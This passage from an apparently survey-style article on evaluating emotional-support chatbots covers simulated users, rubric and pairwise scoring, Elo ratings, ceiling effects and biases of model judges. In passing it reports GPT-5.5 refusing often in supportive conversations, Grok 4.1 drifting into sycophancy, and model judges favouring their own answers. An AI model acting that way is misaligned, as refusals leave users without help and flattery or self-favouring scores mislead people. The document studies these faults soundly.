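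Training a model to imitate people can also make it worse at playing its part. UserLM, which was trained on real chat logs, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index, from 0 to 100, of how closely simulators resemble people. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, the best simulator scored 76.0, and UserLM scored 62.0. The three other models trained to imitate people also scored well below the best general models.

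The choice of transcripts also matters, because people who post on Reddit may not resemble those who confide in a chatbot. Heo and colleagues found that clients in spoken counselling were wordier and disclosed less.

### Building in resistance

Asking a model to be more difficult does not reliably fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their findings and tried them on 50 tasks. Some habits became more like those of real people, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

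A more elaborate approach limits what the simulated user can draw on. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) gives each of a simulated client's memories a trust threshold between 1 and 4. Trust starts at 2.5 and, after each reply, either stays the same or changes by 0.25 or 0.5. If the therapist asks about a childhood rejection before trust is high enough, the model cannot access that memory, and the client may answer curtly, change the subject or push back.

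Annotators with a background in psychology rated 80 conversations without knowing which simulator had produced them. *PatientAct* averaged 4.15 out of 5 for behaving like a real person in therapy, compared with 3.52 for the best older simulator. When the researchers put the whole profile into the instructions instead of withholding part of it, the rating for resistance fell from 3.82 to 2.78. Withholding information from the model evidently works better than instructing it not to reveal that information. As a judge, GPT-5.4 preferred a simplified version that the annotators had rated lower on every criterion. However, the annotators had no real clients for comparison, and the study didn't test whether more realistic simulated clients lead to a better ranking of chatbots.

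Simulated users can also resist in unrealistic ways. Some of the novice counsellors in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) felt the simulated patient was stuck in a loop of refusal. One said it turned down every suggestion "in the nicest way possible", whereas most real people just lie. Timing is part of the problem, so *Beyond Compliance* (2026) scores a simulated client on whether it resists at the right moments. A fixed timetable like that of Deng and colleagues can't ensure this.

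### Persona drift and shared faults

Persona drift is a simulated user's gradual departure from its assigned character. A guarded Maya might be telling the chatbot everything by the fourth turn, regardless of what the chatbot has said. To check for drift, a tester can label the finished conversation and compare the labels with the profile. When Heo and colleagues did this, the users GPT-5 simulated all showed the same level of engagement, whichever level their profiles called for. On resistance, simulators working from instructions had F1 scores between 0.24 and 0.37, and the simulator trained on Reddit data scored only 0.43. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, since human annotators agreed with one another on just 57 percent of them.

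Discarding conversations in which the simulated user drifts out of character can introduce a new bias. If a very warm chatbot tends to cause this drift, it loses more conversations than other chatbots do, and the remaining conversations are no longer comparable. A check that is too strict would also penalise lifelike behaviour. In *REALTALK*, some people kept the same manner with both partners and others changed it considerably. A check should therefore require the facts of a profile to stay the same but allow the user's mood to respond to the conversation.

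Running a benchmark with several simulators can't remove a fault they all share, and Zhou and colleagues found similar broad gaps between simulated and real users across all 31 simulators they tested. They recommend that real people repeat a small, varied selection of the tasks and that researchers report whether the ranking holds. Volunteers with a script can do this for customer service, but a test of emotional support would ideally involve people with troubles of their own, whom a bad chatbot could seriously harm.

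## Rubric scores, pairwise comparison and ceiling effects

A judge can score a finished conversation in two ways. It can mark the transcript on its own against written criteria, which gives a rubric score, or it can compare two models' transcripts of the same scenario and choose the better one. A formula then combines many such choices into a rating. EQ-Bench 3, which Paech released in 2025 as a successor to his 2023 test, uses both methods on the same scenarios.

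### Two scores from 45 scenarios

Most of EQ-Bench 3's 45 scenarios consist of prewritten messages over three turns, according to *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI's announcement of a model the company had tested on the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues list EQ-Bench 3 among the tests in which a model cannot affect what the user says next. It is still largely static, although its tasks are much more open than rating four emotions from 0 to 10.

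In the role-play scenarios, the model takes part in a tense conversation, such as one about parenting or work. According to EQ-Bench's documentation, the model must write down what it and the other people are thinking and feeling before it replies. At the end, it comments on its own performance. In the analysis scenarios, it reads a transcript and explains what is going on between the people. The judge, by default Claude Sonnet 3.7, may therefore see reflections that a real user would never read, and a model that explains feelings well could score higher because of them even if its replies are clumsy.

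For the rubric score, the judge marks each scenario on several criteria from 0 to 20, and the software scales the result to 100. For the pairwise comparison, it decides which of two models did better on each criterion, and by how much. EQ-Bench's leaderboard page lists eight criteria:

- demonstrated empathy
- practical use of emotional intelligence
- depth of insight
- social dexterity
- emotional reasoning
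- validating or challenging the person, as the scene requires
- fitting the message to the audience and context
- overall emotional intelligence

The leaderboard also shows marks for traits such as warmth and moralising, but these don't count towards the rating.

The software truncates both models' outputs before a pairwise comparison because judges can favour long answers. It usually leaves them whole for the rubric, so the two scores can be based on different texts. Suppose a long reply to Maya ends with the one question that would have got her talking about the quarrel with Jonas. The judge reads that question when it fills in the rubric, but truncation may remove it before the pairwise comparison.

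Rubric marking costs about $1.50 for one run of the benchmark, and a pairwise rating costs $10 to $20. According to the documentation, the rubric is much worse than the pairwise rating at telling models apart, "especially at the top ability range".

In November 2025, the two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 had the highest ratings on Paech's benchmark, 1586 with reasoning and 1585 without. xAI computed these scores itself with the official software. Newer models have since replaced both. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues reported rubric scores for some of these newer models, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself 77.8 and GLM-5.2 74.9. These scores can't be compared with those on the official leaderboard because the judge was different.

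EQ-Bench 4 followed in 2026, with up to 120 personas, 16-turn conversations and three judges. Longer conversations give models more chances to differ. Using three judges reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences, but not of preferences all three share.

### From choices to a rating

Elo ratings come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings corresponds to a probability of winning, and *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual formula:

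P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If they are equal, each player wins half the time. If A leads by 25 points, the power of ten is about 0.87, and A wins 1/1.87 of the comparisons, or 54 percent. The lead can also be calculated from the win rate. Winning 90 percent of comparisons means odds of 9 to 1, and 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 9 gives a lead of 382 points.

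To find the ratings, a program can start every model at the same value and work through the comparisons one at a time. The winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) rated the answers in an experiment on AI and productivity this way, with a step size of 32. If A has 1525 points and B has 1500, the formula predicts that A wins 53.6 percent of the time, so A gains 32 × 0.464 = 14.8 points if it wins and loses 32 × 0.536 = 17.2 if it is beaten. If A does win 53.6 percent of the time, its gains and losses cancel out, and the gap stays at about 25 points. The study calls this "grading on a curve", because an answer's rating depends on the answers it is compared with.

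When ratings are updated after each comparison, the order of the comparisons affects the result. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by giving each chatbot a single strength value and fitting these values to all the choices at once. Scale AI describes this procedure for one of its rankings, where a tie counts as half a win. A simple conversion then puts the strengths on the Elo scale.

The percentages above are only a rough guide for EQ-Bench 3. Its leaderboard page describes a Bradley–Terry model, while the software's documentation describes TrueSkill, a related system that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. The software takes the margin of each win into account, so a model with many narrow wins may be rated the same as one with fewer but larger wins. The leaderboard also normalises the ratings, which can change how many points correspond to a given win rate.

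Small leads also take many comparisons to confirm. If each comparison is an independent win or loss, a model that wins 54 percent of them needs about 625 comparisons for its win rate to be two standard errors above 50 percent. One verdict on each of 45 scenarios would be far too few. EQ-Bench 3 collects eight verdicts per comparison, but a judge that rates one reply higher for empathy will probably rate it higher for insight too, so these verdicts add much less information than eight separate comparisons would.

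### Four causes of bunched scores

A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch near the top of a scale, so that the test no longer shows real differences. This has happened with static tests such as HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning on which leading models all score close to 95 percent. But high, similar scores don't prove that a test is missing real differences, because the models may be equally good. To find out, a tester can change one part of the test at a time and keep the rest fixed.

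| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Easy scenarios | Use harder scenarios with the same judge and scale | Scores fall and spread out |
| A coarse scale | Allow finer marks for the same transcripts | A stable order appears among models that were tied |
| A lenient judge | Plant serious faults in good transcripts | Marks barely fall |
| Real equality | Make all three changes and add many pairwise comparisons | Models stay level, and each wins about half the time |

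EYT-Bench contains a good example of easy scenarios. Most models helped nearly all the simulated users with demographic profiles reach their goal, but success rates varied widely for users whose profiles came from long conversations. The same models were tested with both groups, and the same judge gave a yes-or-no verdict, which is the coarsest possible scale. A coarse scale or a lenient judge therefore can't by itself explain the high success rates for the demographic profiles.

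Averaging can make a coarse scale finer, but only if the judge's marks vary among competent replies. Gong and colleagues build the empathy mark in EYT-Bench from five parts, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1, so a reply can get only 11 different totals. If one chatbot's replies earn full marks slightly more often than another's, the difference will show in an average over hundreds of turns. If the judge gives full marks to every competent reply, more turns won't help. A fine scale can have the same problem. EQ-Bench 3 allows 21 marks per criterion, but a judge that gives 16, 17 or 18 to everything decent is in practice using a three-point scale.

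Deliberately adding faults to conversations helps to distinguish a coarse scale from a lenient judge. On a coarse scale, a small fault may not change the mark, but a serious one should still lower it. A lenient judge does not lower the mark even for a serious fault. *RankJudge* (2026), a system that generates test conversations for judges, pairs good conversations with flawed ones and has judges mark each separately from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the good conversations over 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges, the gap was less than 1 point, so their rubric scores would be of little use for assessing any chatbot. *EMPATH* (2026) checks for leniency by having the same judge re-mark the same conversations under a stricter rubric.

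A strict judge doesn't necessarily separate models better. Huang and colleagues had three judges apply the EQ-Bench 3 rubric to seven systems built on the same small Qwen model. The last column of this table gives the standard deviation across three runs, averaged over the seven systems.

| Judge | Highest score | Lowest score | Range | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.53 | 28.75 | 28.78 | 1.43 |
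| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.60 | 23.95 | 35.65 | 1.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.65 | 24.15 | 13.50 | 0.62 |

One system got 59.60 from Gemini but 37.65 from GPT-5.5, so the absolute score depends heavily on the judge. All three judges put the same two systems at the top and the same one at the bottom. GPT-5.5 was much the strictest with the better systems, and its scores were the most tightly bunched. They were far from the top of the scale, so the bunching wasn't due to a ceiling. Even so, the three judges separated the whole group about equally well on a rough measure, the range of a judge's scores divided by their variation between runs. This ratio was about 22 for GPT-5.5, 20 for DeepSeek and 18 for Gemini.

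EYT-Bench's empathy scores also cluster below the top of the scale. With the demographic profiles, nearly all the models averaged between 3.45 and 3.86 out of 5. Gong and colleagues contrast this with a task in which the models had to pick the user's hidden intention from eight categories. With the other set of profiles, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 80 percent of the time, while the Doubao Seed and Qwen3.5 models were right 8 to 15 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

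The intention task shows that the models differ in one relevant skill, but their replies may still have been about equally empathic, so the judge did not necessarily miss a large difference in empathy. The models named the intention in response to a separate prompt, and a chatbot can write a considerate reply without choosing the right label. Lv and colleagues found this kind of split between answers to questions and free replies.

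The exception was GPT-5.5, which averaged less than 2 out of 5 for empathy. Gong and colleagues attribute this to frequent refusals and replies written as if it were carrying out a task. The same model scored 83.4 on the EQ-Bench 3 rubric. The different judges may explain part of the contrast, but doing well on EQ-Bench 3's 45 mostly scripted scenarios evidently doesn't guarantee a high mark in freer conversations.

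Real equality is the hardest of the four explanations to establish. Two very different models can each win half of their comparisons if one wins whenever the user needs comfort and the other whenever the user needs to be contradicted. Testers should therefore look at win rates for each kind of scenario as well as the overall rate.

Ties raise a similar problem. Two models may tie because they are equally able, or because the scenario was so easy that both replied perfectly. Rating systems usually treat a tie like a draw in chess and adjust both models' ratings. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question this practice in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*.

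### A ranking without a standard

Pairwise comparison helps with two of the four causes, coarse scales and general leniency, because a judge that would give two transcripts 17 out of 20 can still choose between them. In *RankJudge*, pairwise choices separated strong judges from weak ones better than separate marks did, although the two resulting rankings had a rank correlation of 0.81. Lv and colleagues, in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), give another reason to prefer comparisons. A judge's standards can drift when it gives absolute marks, so that a 7 early on isn't worth the same as a 7 later.

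Pairwise comparison doesn't make easy scenarios harder. If both replies are as good as the situation allows, judges can choose between them only by taste. Pairwise ratings also don't guarantee a wide spread between models. On 22 November 2026, after about 1.5 million human votes on 425 models, Arena (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,525 points, 4 points ahead of the second model. On the usual scale, a 4-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.6 percent, and confirming a lead that small would take about 30,000 direct comparisons.

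The larger drawback is that a rating no longer shows how good a model is. An example run in the EQ-Bench 3 documentation compares two Mistral models only with each other. Their ratings are 1273 and 1127, exactly 73 points above and below 1200. Two excellent models or two terrible ones could have produced the same ratings. The rubric scores from that run, 83.7 and 76.8, are at least meant to describe how well each model did.

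The same loss of information led Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to stop updating its data on a short-story benchmark. Judges marked the stories from 0 to 10 until August 2025, when the benchmark switched to pairwise comparisons, with ratings that depend on which models are in the pool. As Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* explains, a model's rating can now change even if its stories don't. Epoch AI kept the old marks and left out the new ratings because its index, which combines many benchmarks, needs scores on a fixed scale.

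Pairwise comparison can miss a mistake that both replies share, as a conversation in xAI's announcement shows. A user writes that they miss their cat so much it hurts. The older version of Grok replies briefly that losing a pet is painful and asks for a favourite memory. Grok 4.1 writes a longer, more vivid reply about the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep and assures the user, "You gave them a good life, and they knew it." Both replies assume that the cat is dead, but the user hasn't said so. They might be away from home for a month, or the cat might have gone missing yesterday. Neither reply includes a question about what happened. A pairwise judge still has to choose a winner or call a tie, and many judges would prefer the second reply. If every model makes the same assumption, it doesn't lower any model's rating. A judge using a rubric with a criterion for unfounded assumptions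 could give them all lower scores.

A chatbot can also get a high rating while telling people what they want to hear, a fault The Decoder discusses in its news report on the launch, *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*.

A rubric doesn't automatically provide a trustworthy standard either, since the same system received scores of 59.60 and 37.65. Trained counsellors could answer the same scenarios, and their replies could be entered as another player with a fixed rating. A chatbot's rating would then show how often the judge prefers it to a competent person. The judge could still be wrong, but readers would know what the rating means.

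### A slight preference and a large gap

Pairwise comparison is sensitive because it can turn a slight but consistent preference into a large lead, which also makes its results easy to misread. Suppose two chatbots give Maya equally perceptive advice, but one always opens with a warm phrase that the judge likes a little. On a rubric, the phrase might add half a mark out of 20. In a direct comparison, the judge may choose the reply with the warm phrase nine times out of ten because the two are otherwise equally good. If the rating counts only wins, that chatbot leads by 382 points, the same lead it would have if it were far more helpful in nine conversations out of ten.

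An Elo gap therefore measures how consistently a judge prefers one model, not how much better that model is. EQ-Bench 3 reduces this problem by recording the margin of each win, but this works only if the judge's margins are sensible. Reporting rubric scores alongside the ratings also helps. If two models are several hundred Elo points apart but have nearly equal rubric scores, the rubric may have reached its ceiling or the judge may favour a particular style. Rewriting the replies in a common style, without changing their advice, and comparing them again would help to show which.

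More data of the same kind won't remove a steady preference, but will only narrow the margin of error around the wrong value. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* adds that redundant data can make it worse, because Elo-based ratings can reinforce existing biases. If a benchmark has ten near-copies of a scenario in which a soft tone wins and only one in which the user needs a firm answer, the rating will mostly reflect the soft tone. EQ-Bench 3 has only 45 scenarios, so their mix matters a good deal.

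Some benchmark builders try to correct for style directly. Lv and colleagues penalised length in steps, so that a reply well over 300 English words had to be better by a whole level of preference just to draw. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Arena, instead estimated the effect of style from the votes themselves. It added differences between the two replies, such as their length, to the Bradley–Terry model:

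log-odds(A beats B) = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (difference in length)

The fitting procedure estimates the models' strengths together with w, the weight that voters give to length. If long replies win more often whichever model writes them, that advantage is counted in w and not in the strength of a long-winded model. The formula can include several features, each with its own weight.

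The method requires someone to decide what counts as style, as LMSYS acknowledges. Length is easy to count, and in most tasks few people would call it part of an answer's quality. In emotional support, style is much harder to separate from quality. The phrase "let's figure this out together", which Gemini often used in EIBench, could be a mannerism or could be what makes a lonely person feel less alone. Subtracting its effect would treat it as a mannerism before anyone had checked whether it helps.

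## Biases of model judges

A bias is an error that keeps pushing scores in the same direction, as when a model judge slightly overrates replies with warm openings. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists the biases that most later work starts from: position bias, length bias and self-preference. Later researchers added family preference.

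| Bias | What the judge favours | Example | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias | A reply because of where it stands in the prompt | Of two replies to Maya, the first one wins, whichever it is | Swap the replies and ask again |
| Length bias | A longer reply, beyond what the extra words are worth | A reply that expresses the same sympathy three times beats one that expresses it once | Pad a reply without adding anything new |
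| Self-preference | Its own output, beyond what quality justifies | A judge ranks its own reply to Maya first, while other judges rank it third | Have the writer and other judges rate the same reply |
| Family preference | The output of related models, beyond what quality justifies | A judge that wrote neither reply still favours the one from its maker's smaller model | Have related and unrelated judges rate the same reply |

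### Order and length

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then had three judges compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65 percent of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24 percent. When their verdicts differed, it was usually because the judge picked whichever answer came first. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 9 percent.

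Newer judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers biases them. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from the spring of 2026, on general questions. They showed every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. The first answer's share of wins differed from half by 0.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 with Qwen 3 8B. The last two also gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable, so a high reliability figure can't rule this bias out.

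The same model can also show little bias in one study and a strong bias in another. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of 4.1 points in Claude Haiku 4.5. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, Haiku strongly preferred the second text, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language models it tested as judges. None of these studies used emotional support conversations, so benchmark builders would have to run the order swap on their own transcripts to know how biased their judge is.

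The evidence on length is mixed too. For all 21 of Norman and colleagues' judges, the correlation between a difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This correlation doesn't hold quality fixed, so it's weaker evidence than a padding test. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken conversations of several turns, model judges favoured longer replies by 17.3 percent and people by 12.9 percent. People therefore shared most of the judges' preference, and some of it may have been justified.

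### When a judge that favours itself is right

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge that scores its own replies highly may be right. Suppose a model compares its replies to Maya with a rival's in 100 conversations and picks its own in 70. If its replies are better in those 70, it has made no mistake. Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether the judges they tested had this bias. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25 percent higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

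One solution is to compare the judge with an outside estimate of quality, which researchers call a gold judgment. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three models from other families and subtracted:

self-preference = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judges give them

Gold judges gave Qwen2.5-72B a win rate of 54.5 percent against Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen's win rate was 52.3 percent when Qwen was the judge and 50 percent when Llama was. Measured against the gold judges, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5. Without the gold judges' scores, the difference between the two models' judgments would have suggested that Qwen favored itself.

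The gold judges are models as well, and they agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 test pairs. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people as the outside standard instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 prompt–completion pairs. Three trained annotators rated each answer, and the nine models judged them all. Some judges are lenient with everyone, so the researchers fitted an equation that separates leniency from favouritism. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, it is:

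judge's score = leniency + b × human score + s (if the judge wrote the answer) + f (if a relative wrote it)

Here b is how closely the judge follows the human scores, s is self-preference and f is family preference. When leniency is 0, b is 0.8 and s is 0.25, an answer that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.4 from the judge if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it itself.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most scores lay between 0.9 and 1, but they still mattered because the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size.

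### The correction of January 2026

Even a perfect gold judgment leaves one source of error. A model tends to write a bad answer when the question is too hard for it, and then it may also be unable to tell good answers from bad. If it guesses, it will pick its own inferior answer about half the time, even without favouring it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by changing who wrote the losing answer. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than an opponent's, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the opponent's:

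self-preference = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)

Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in Chen and colleagues' study, had appeared to overrate itself by 41.7 points. Roytburg and colleagues reused the data and found that the model favoured its own answer with a probability of 49.8 percent when that answer was the worse one. It favoured other models' losing answers just as often, so it was in effect choosing at random. Gemma-2-9B favoured its own losing answers with a probability of 43.5 percent, and 22.9 points of that remained after the correction, which is a real preference.

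Across 37,448 comparisons, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. After correction for this uncertainty, only 51 percent of the earlier findings were still statistically significant. The correction removed 89 percent of the measured self-preference on mathematics and code, but less on open-ended tasks such as following general instructions (79 percent) or answering truthfully (68 percent). Emotional support is closer to the open-ended tasks. The method is also least reliable on those tasks, because two answers can both lose to the same opponent without being equally bad.

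### Self-preference in current models

The newest study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), reaches a firmer conclusion about whether models favour their own answers. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the names of the models hidden. For every answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. An answer that its own model ranks third and the others rank fifth on average scores +2, which means the model placed its own answer two ranks higher than the others did.

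All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Guessing can't explain this, because a judge that guesses ranks its own answers near the middle on average. That would help models with weak answers and hurt models with strong ones, but the models with strong answers gained too.

The same models also held 200 consultations each with a simulated patient, which is much closer to a dynamic benchmark. Self-preference fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 places and did not clearly change with the number of turns the judges read (two, four, six or eight). The criteria included accuracy and completeness, so the figures may differ for empathy.

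A judge can favour its own writing without recognising it. If a model has learned that questions comfort people, it will ask Maya more questions and give higher marks to replies that ask them. Ansari and colleagues found that telling judges which model had written each reply slightly weakened self-preference. This fits this explanation better than deliberate favouritism, although the leaderboard is distorted either way.

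Model judges can favour their own answers even when they score with a detailed checklist. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used some criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points and affected criteria about communication more than those about accuracy. The bias was considerably worse in pairwise comparisons, the method that separates models best, than in rubric scores.

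### Favouring relatives

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied family preference in four older open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. They collected 9,312 judgments, and no model judged its own text.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour models from their own family by keeping the candidate fixed and changing the judge. Qwen answers earned 62.0 percent of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the other judges. Yi answers earned 49.7 percent from the Yi judge and 42.1 percent from the others, so both families had a bias of 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's support for its relatives with its support for other candidates instead gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi. This method confuses bias with answer quality, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

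The bias was 3.4 percentage points for Llama, 8.4 for Gemma and 6.7 overall. Raising a win rate from 50 to 56.7 percent corresponds to about 47 points on the usual Elo scale, far more than the gaps between the top models on many leaderboards.

Judges may favor text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as other text. When the researchers controlled for predictability, the statistical effect of family shrank by 61 percent. This is only a correlation, but a similar bias toward familiar text could explain why each of the two simulators in EIBench gave its own model a higher score.

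### Biases that judges share

All these methods compare one judge with other models or with people. A comparison with only other models can't reveal a bias that all the models share.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) looked for such biases by comparing model judges' ratings with human ratings. The 25 models wrote 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies, with no judge rating models from its own company, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. One trait was verbosity, meaning needless disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

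The judges appear to rely on length much more than people do, but noise in the human ratings accounts for a good part of the gap. The reliability of those ratings was only 0.31, so their correlation with any other measure could not have exceeded about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31). Dividing the human ratings' correlation with length, 0.44, by 0.56 gives a corrected figure of about 0.79. That is still below the judges' 0.87, but the difference is small and uncertain.

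Contreras also had the models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with them, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Correcting for noise raises the human figure only to 0.26, so noise explains little of the gap. The gap may mean that models and judges share an idea of a good assistant that people don't fully accept. If so, a chatbot could do well with every judge by fitting that idea. But the pattern appeared on only one of five traits and was barely significant, and Contreras calls it suggestive.

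Adding judges can't remove a shared bias, as a simple sum shows:

judge's score = quality + shared error + the judge's own error

Suppose a reply to Maya deserves a 6, but every judge adds 1 point because the reply opens warmly. Three judges also make individual errors of +0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, so they give it 7.6, 6.6 and 6.8. The individual errors cancel out, but the average is 7, still a point too high. With a hundred judges, the average would still be about 7.

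Model judges often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1 percent of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

### The Language Model Council

The *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early test of a panel of model judges on emotional intelligence. Twenty models expanded short scenarios from EmoBench into 100 dilemmas. In one, a woman's younger brother is being bullied and begs her not to tell their parents. Every model replied to every dilemma, and all 20 then judged the replies by comparing each with the reply from a reference model, Qwen1.5-32B, in both orders.

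Twelve of the 20 models rated themselves higher than the council did. This is weak evidence of self-preference, since about ten would do so by chance if none were biased. Leaving out these self-ratings hardly changed the ranking.

For comparison, 102 people gave 1,343 ratings of replies from nine of the models. The council's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking. DBRX, one of the council's members, matched the human ranking about as well on its own, but it clearly separated only 50.5 percent of the pairs of models, compared with 90.5 percent for the council. The extra judges therefore made the ranking more precise without bringing it noticeably closer to human opinion. The human raters agreed with one another on only 51.9 percent of individual comparisons, and they were reading about somebody else's dilemma.

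The council's votes alone can't show whether two of its rankings reflect bias or the quality of the replies. Qwen1.5-110B came first, ahead of GPT-4o, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it benefited from being compared with a smaller model from the same family. Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with replies that averaged 115 words, although the prompt suggested a limit of 250. Its predecessor averaged 228 words and came fourth. The judges may have penalized Gemini 1.5 Pro's replies for being short, or the replies may have had too little substance to be helpful.

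### What each remedy does

The simplest remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair twice, with the order of the replies swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This cancels the bias but loses information. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, 55.4 percent of the verdicts reversed, so more than half the pairs became ties, including some where one reply was really better. If the judge reports probabilities, averaging them over both orders loses less information.

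Controlling for length stops a chatbot from winning by padding its replies. Testers can cut replies, penalise long ones or estimate the effect of length and subtract it. They need to check the correction for each judge, because *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias varies between model families. Testers can also rewrite all replies in a common style, which reduces self-preference as well. When Chen and colleagues did this, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But in emotional support, rewriting may remove part of what makes a reply good.

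Excluding a judge from rating its own family addresses self-preference and family preference directly, but it can make the scores unfair in another way if judges differ in strictness. On the EQ-Bench 3 rubric, for example, GPT-5.5 was much stricter than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the better systems. If a panel excludes GPT-5.5 only when marking GPT models, all the other models are still marked by a very strict judge. Testers can avoid this by using judges from families that have no model in the ranking or, if that isn't possible, adjust for each judge's usual strictness before averaging.

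Using judges from several model families dilutes the preferences of any one family. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. But if each judge favours models from its own family, every company with a judge on the panel gets a vote biased in its favour, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. In Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the panel's members altered 18.5 percent of the pairwise results.

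Bias also depends on the wording of the judge's task. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5 percent by having judges compare replies on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict.

None of these remedies reliably removes a preference that all the judges share. To detect such a preference, testers could take a sample of replies, add a warm opening or some padding to each, and have both the judges and people score the two versions. If the addition raises the judges' scores but not the people's, the judges have a bias that a panel of similar models would not have revealed.

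## What agreement between judges and humans shows

A comparison between model judges and people is only as good as the people's ratings, and two research teams disagree about how good those are. Kumar and colleagues (2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) measured model judges against experts in empathic communication. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, argue that human ratings of emotional support are too inconsistent to serve as a standard, so benchmarks have to be validated without them. Their team, at Cylingo, is different from the one that trained Qwen2.5-7B for emotional support, whose paper also has a first author called Huang.

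### Weighted kappa

Two raters who use the same few marks will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The weighted version that Kumar and colleagues report also squares the gap between two marks, so a miss by two points counts four times as much as a miss by one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing every mark by the first rater with every mark by the second. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

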